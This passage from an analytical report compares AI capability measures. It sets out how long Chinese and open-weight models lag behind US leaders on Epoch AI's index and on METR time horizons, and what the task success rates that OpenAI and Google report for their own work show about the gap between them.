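Mistakes in the index can also create a gap. Epoch AI sets its scale so that the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130. Anthropic's first plot gave that score to the October release, which has the same name. Anthropic fixed the mistake in its system card for Opus 4.7. The two Sonnets have horizons of 11 and 20 minutes on TH1.1. If the mistake shifted every score by the difference between them, comparing a score from the first plot with one from the corrected plot would show a false lead of almost four months.

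Even if the two measures correlated perfectly, both could be wrong. Developers train their models on programming and reasoning problems that a computer can check, and both METR's suite and most of the ECI's benchmarks consist of such problems. If this training raises scores on both measures by more than it improves performance on ordinary work, the developer that does the most of it will appear to lead on both.

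### Lags for Chinese and open-weight models

Several published estimates put other models two to eight months behind the American leaders. Epoch AI, using the ECI, estimates that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average since 2023, and open-weight models by about four months in 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, estimates a lag of two to six months using an index with a fixed set of tests.

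| Source | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models on the ECI, average since 2023 | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models on the ECI, 2026 | about 4 months |
| CAISI | Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, 2026 | about 8 months |
| UK AISI | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Frozen index | 2 to 6 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the ECI, July 2026, calendar lag | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

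Few measured time horizons can be compared with these, and all are from TH1. The next table gives the calendar lag for three Chinese models and for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model. For each of these followers, the shorter lag starts at the release of the model with the next-higher time horizon, and the longer lag starts at the release of the model with the next-lower one. Both lags end at the follower's release, so they are slightly shorter than those that end on the day METR added it to the chart.

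| Follower | Release | 50 percent horizon | Lag at 50 percent | 80 percent horizon | Lag at 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 min | 6 to 7.5 months | 4 min | 3.5 to 6 months |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 32 min | 6 to 7 months | 4 min | 8.5 to 11 months |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 45 min | 5 to 8 months | 7 min | 5 to 8 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 58 min | 6.5 to 8.5 months | 12 min | 8.5 to 11 months |

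At 50 percent success, interpolating within each range gives the three Chinese models an average lag of about seven months, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. This agreement is better evidence than a match between two public indexes would be, because METR keeps most of its tasks private, while the ECI relies mainly on well-known benchmarks. If Chinese developers had gained their ECI scores chiefly by training for those benchmarks, their lag should be clearly longer on METR's tasks than on the ECI.

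At 80 percent success, the lag was about three months longer for the two models from 2025. Their success rates dropped sooner on tasks of a few minutes, so they trailed further in reliability than in the length of tasks they could sometimes finish. However, the 80 percent horizons are rounded to whole minutes, and a 4-minute horizon falls between leading models at 3 and 5 minutes, so a small error would change the DeepSeek lags by months.

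The 50 percent lags are uncertain too. A factor of two in either direction is a normal error for a single horizon estimate. Kimi K2 Thinking was more than a year behind if its true horizon was 29 minutes, but three to four months behind if it was 116 minutes. That range includes every lag in the first table except Raschka's lowest, so METR's result for one follower is too imprecise to distinguish between them.

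The published lags differ partly because they cover different periods. Epoch AI's seven months is an average over several years, during which the lag changed. On TH1, Qwen2.5-72B, released by Alibaba in September 2024, had about the same five-minute horizon as GPT-4 and was 10 to 18 months behind. DeepSeek-V3 came out three months later and was about six months behind. If the gap has since narrowed, an average that includes the earlier period will be longer than a figure for 2026 alone.

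The lag also depends on which models count as followers. The open-weight group also includes American models such as gpt-oss-120b, so its best model is at least as good as the best Chinese open-weight model. Its lag can therefore be shorter than China's even when two measures agree on how capable Chinese models are. A lag measured for a single model, like the one CAISI reports, also depends on whether that model was its country's best at the time.

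CAISI's estimate of the lag is eight months for DeepSeek V4, while the estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K3 is four to five months. Both models are Chinese and both estimates are from 2026, so dates and groups don't fully explain the difference. Moonshot may have the better model, but CAISI also used its own evaluation, while the Kimi K3 figure comes from a public index. The shorter lag for Kimi K3 would fit with followers doing better on familiar tests, but two models are too few to show that this is the cause.

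A frozen index keeps old and new scores comparable, which is necessary for measuring a lag, but its tests get easier for the leading models every year. Once the best models score near the top, they have little room to improve, so followers close the gap in points even if the leaders are still pulling away on harder work. This may be why the lower end of Raschka's range is the shortest lag in the table.

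The UK AISI figure covers only cyber tasks, so it measures the lag in one skill. That lag could be longer or shorter than the general one because developers differ in how much they train or restrict hacking abilities. METR's suite mixes cyber tasks with software and machine learning tasks, so the two lag estimates are unlikely to match exactly even if both are accurate.

### Success rates on the companies' own work

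OpenAI and Google have each published data on how often AI completes tasks of different lengths within their own companies. OpenAI's September 2026 post on research acceleration included monthly data from January to July, and a November update gave a longer series with a revised method. Google published a similar chart, covering one period, when it released its Gemini Argon model.

From these data, Naam calculates that the 80 percent horizon is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The ECI and METR's trend would predict horizons 41 times as long for Google's models and 33 times as long for OpenAI's.

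Much of that difference comes from how the two kinds of task are timed and scored. An expert who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast as the newcomers whose work METR timed, which would leave a factor of three to four for everything else, including messier work and error in the predictions. Stricter grading probably contributes, since METR found that agents do substantially worse when a person judges the whole result than when a program checks it.

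OpenAI's 16 minutes and Google's nine aren't comparable, for several reasons. If they were, and every company's horizon shrank by the same factor, the ratios between companies would stay the same. OpenAI would then lead Google by 0.83 doublings, or about three and a half months at 131 days per doubling.

Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to 16 minutes, for cases in which a researcher gave the AI an ambiguous or impossible task or its tools failed. Google's nine-minute figure has no such adjustment.

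A small adjustment changes an 80 percent horizon a lot. OpenAI's success rates of 80 percent at 16 minutes and 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours imply a slope (*β*) of about 0.65, though only the 16-minute figure includes Naam's adjustment. If Google's data have the same slope and 5 percent of Google's tasks were impossible, removing those tasks would raise its success rate at nine minutes from 80 to 84 percent and its 80 percent horizon from nine minutes to 14. The gap to OpenAI would shrink to about three and a half weeks.

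With the same slope, Google's success rate at 16 minutes would be about 73 percent, only seven points below OpenAI's 80. Slightly more generous grading at OpenAI could account for the whole difference, as could its staff slightly overestimating how long their tasks would take by hand.

The tasks also differ. Each company's researchers choose which tasks to give an AI, and they use their own code and tools. People who trust a model may give it harder work, which lowers its success rate. Staff may also stop giving a model the kinds of work it does badly, which raises its success rate. Two companies with identical models could therefore report different horizons.

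Finally, the dates don't match, because Google's chart covers one period, while Naam uses the latest data from an OpenAI series that runs for months. Both companies also replaced their models during 2026, so their success rates may combine results from older and newer models. Even if the dates matched, METR's doubling time would be the wrong rate for converting the gap into months, since Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

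These data are more useful for following one company over time, if it keeps the same method. OpenAI revised its method in November, so its September figures should be compared with later ones only after checking that both use the same rules. The data don't cover Anthropic, whose lead over OpenAI was in question in February, because it has published nothing as detailed.

To compare OpenAI and Google on real work, someone would have to run both companies' models on the same sample of jobs, with the same human completion times and graders. The sample would have to include jobs from both companies, because a model may do better with the code and tools of the company that trained it.
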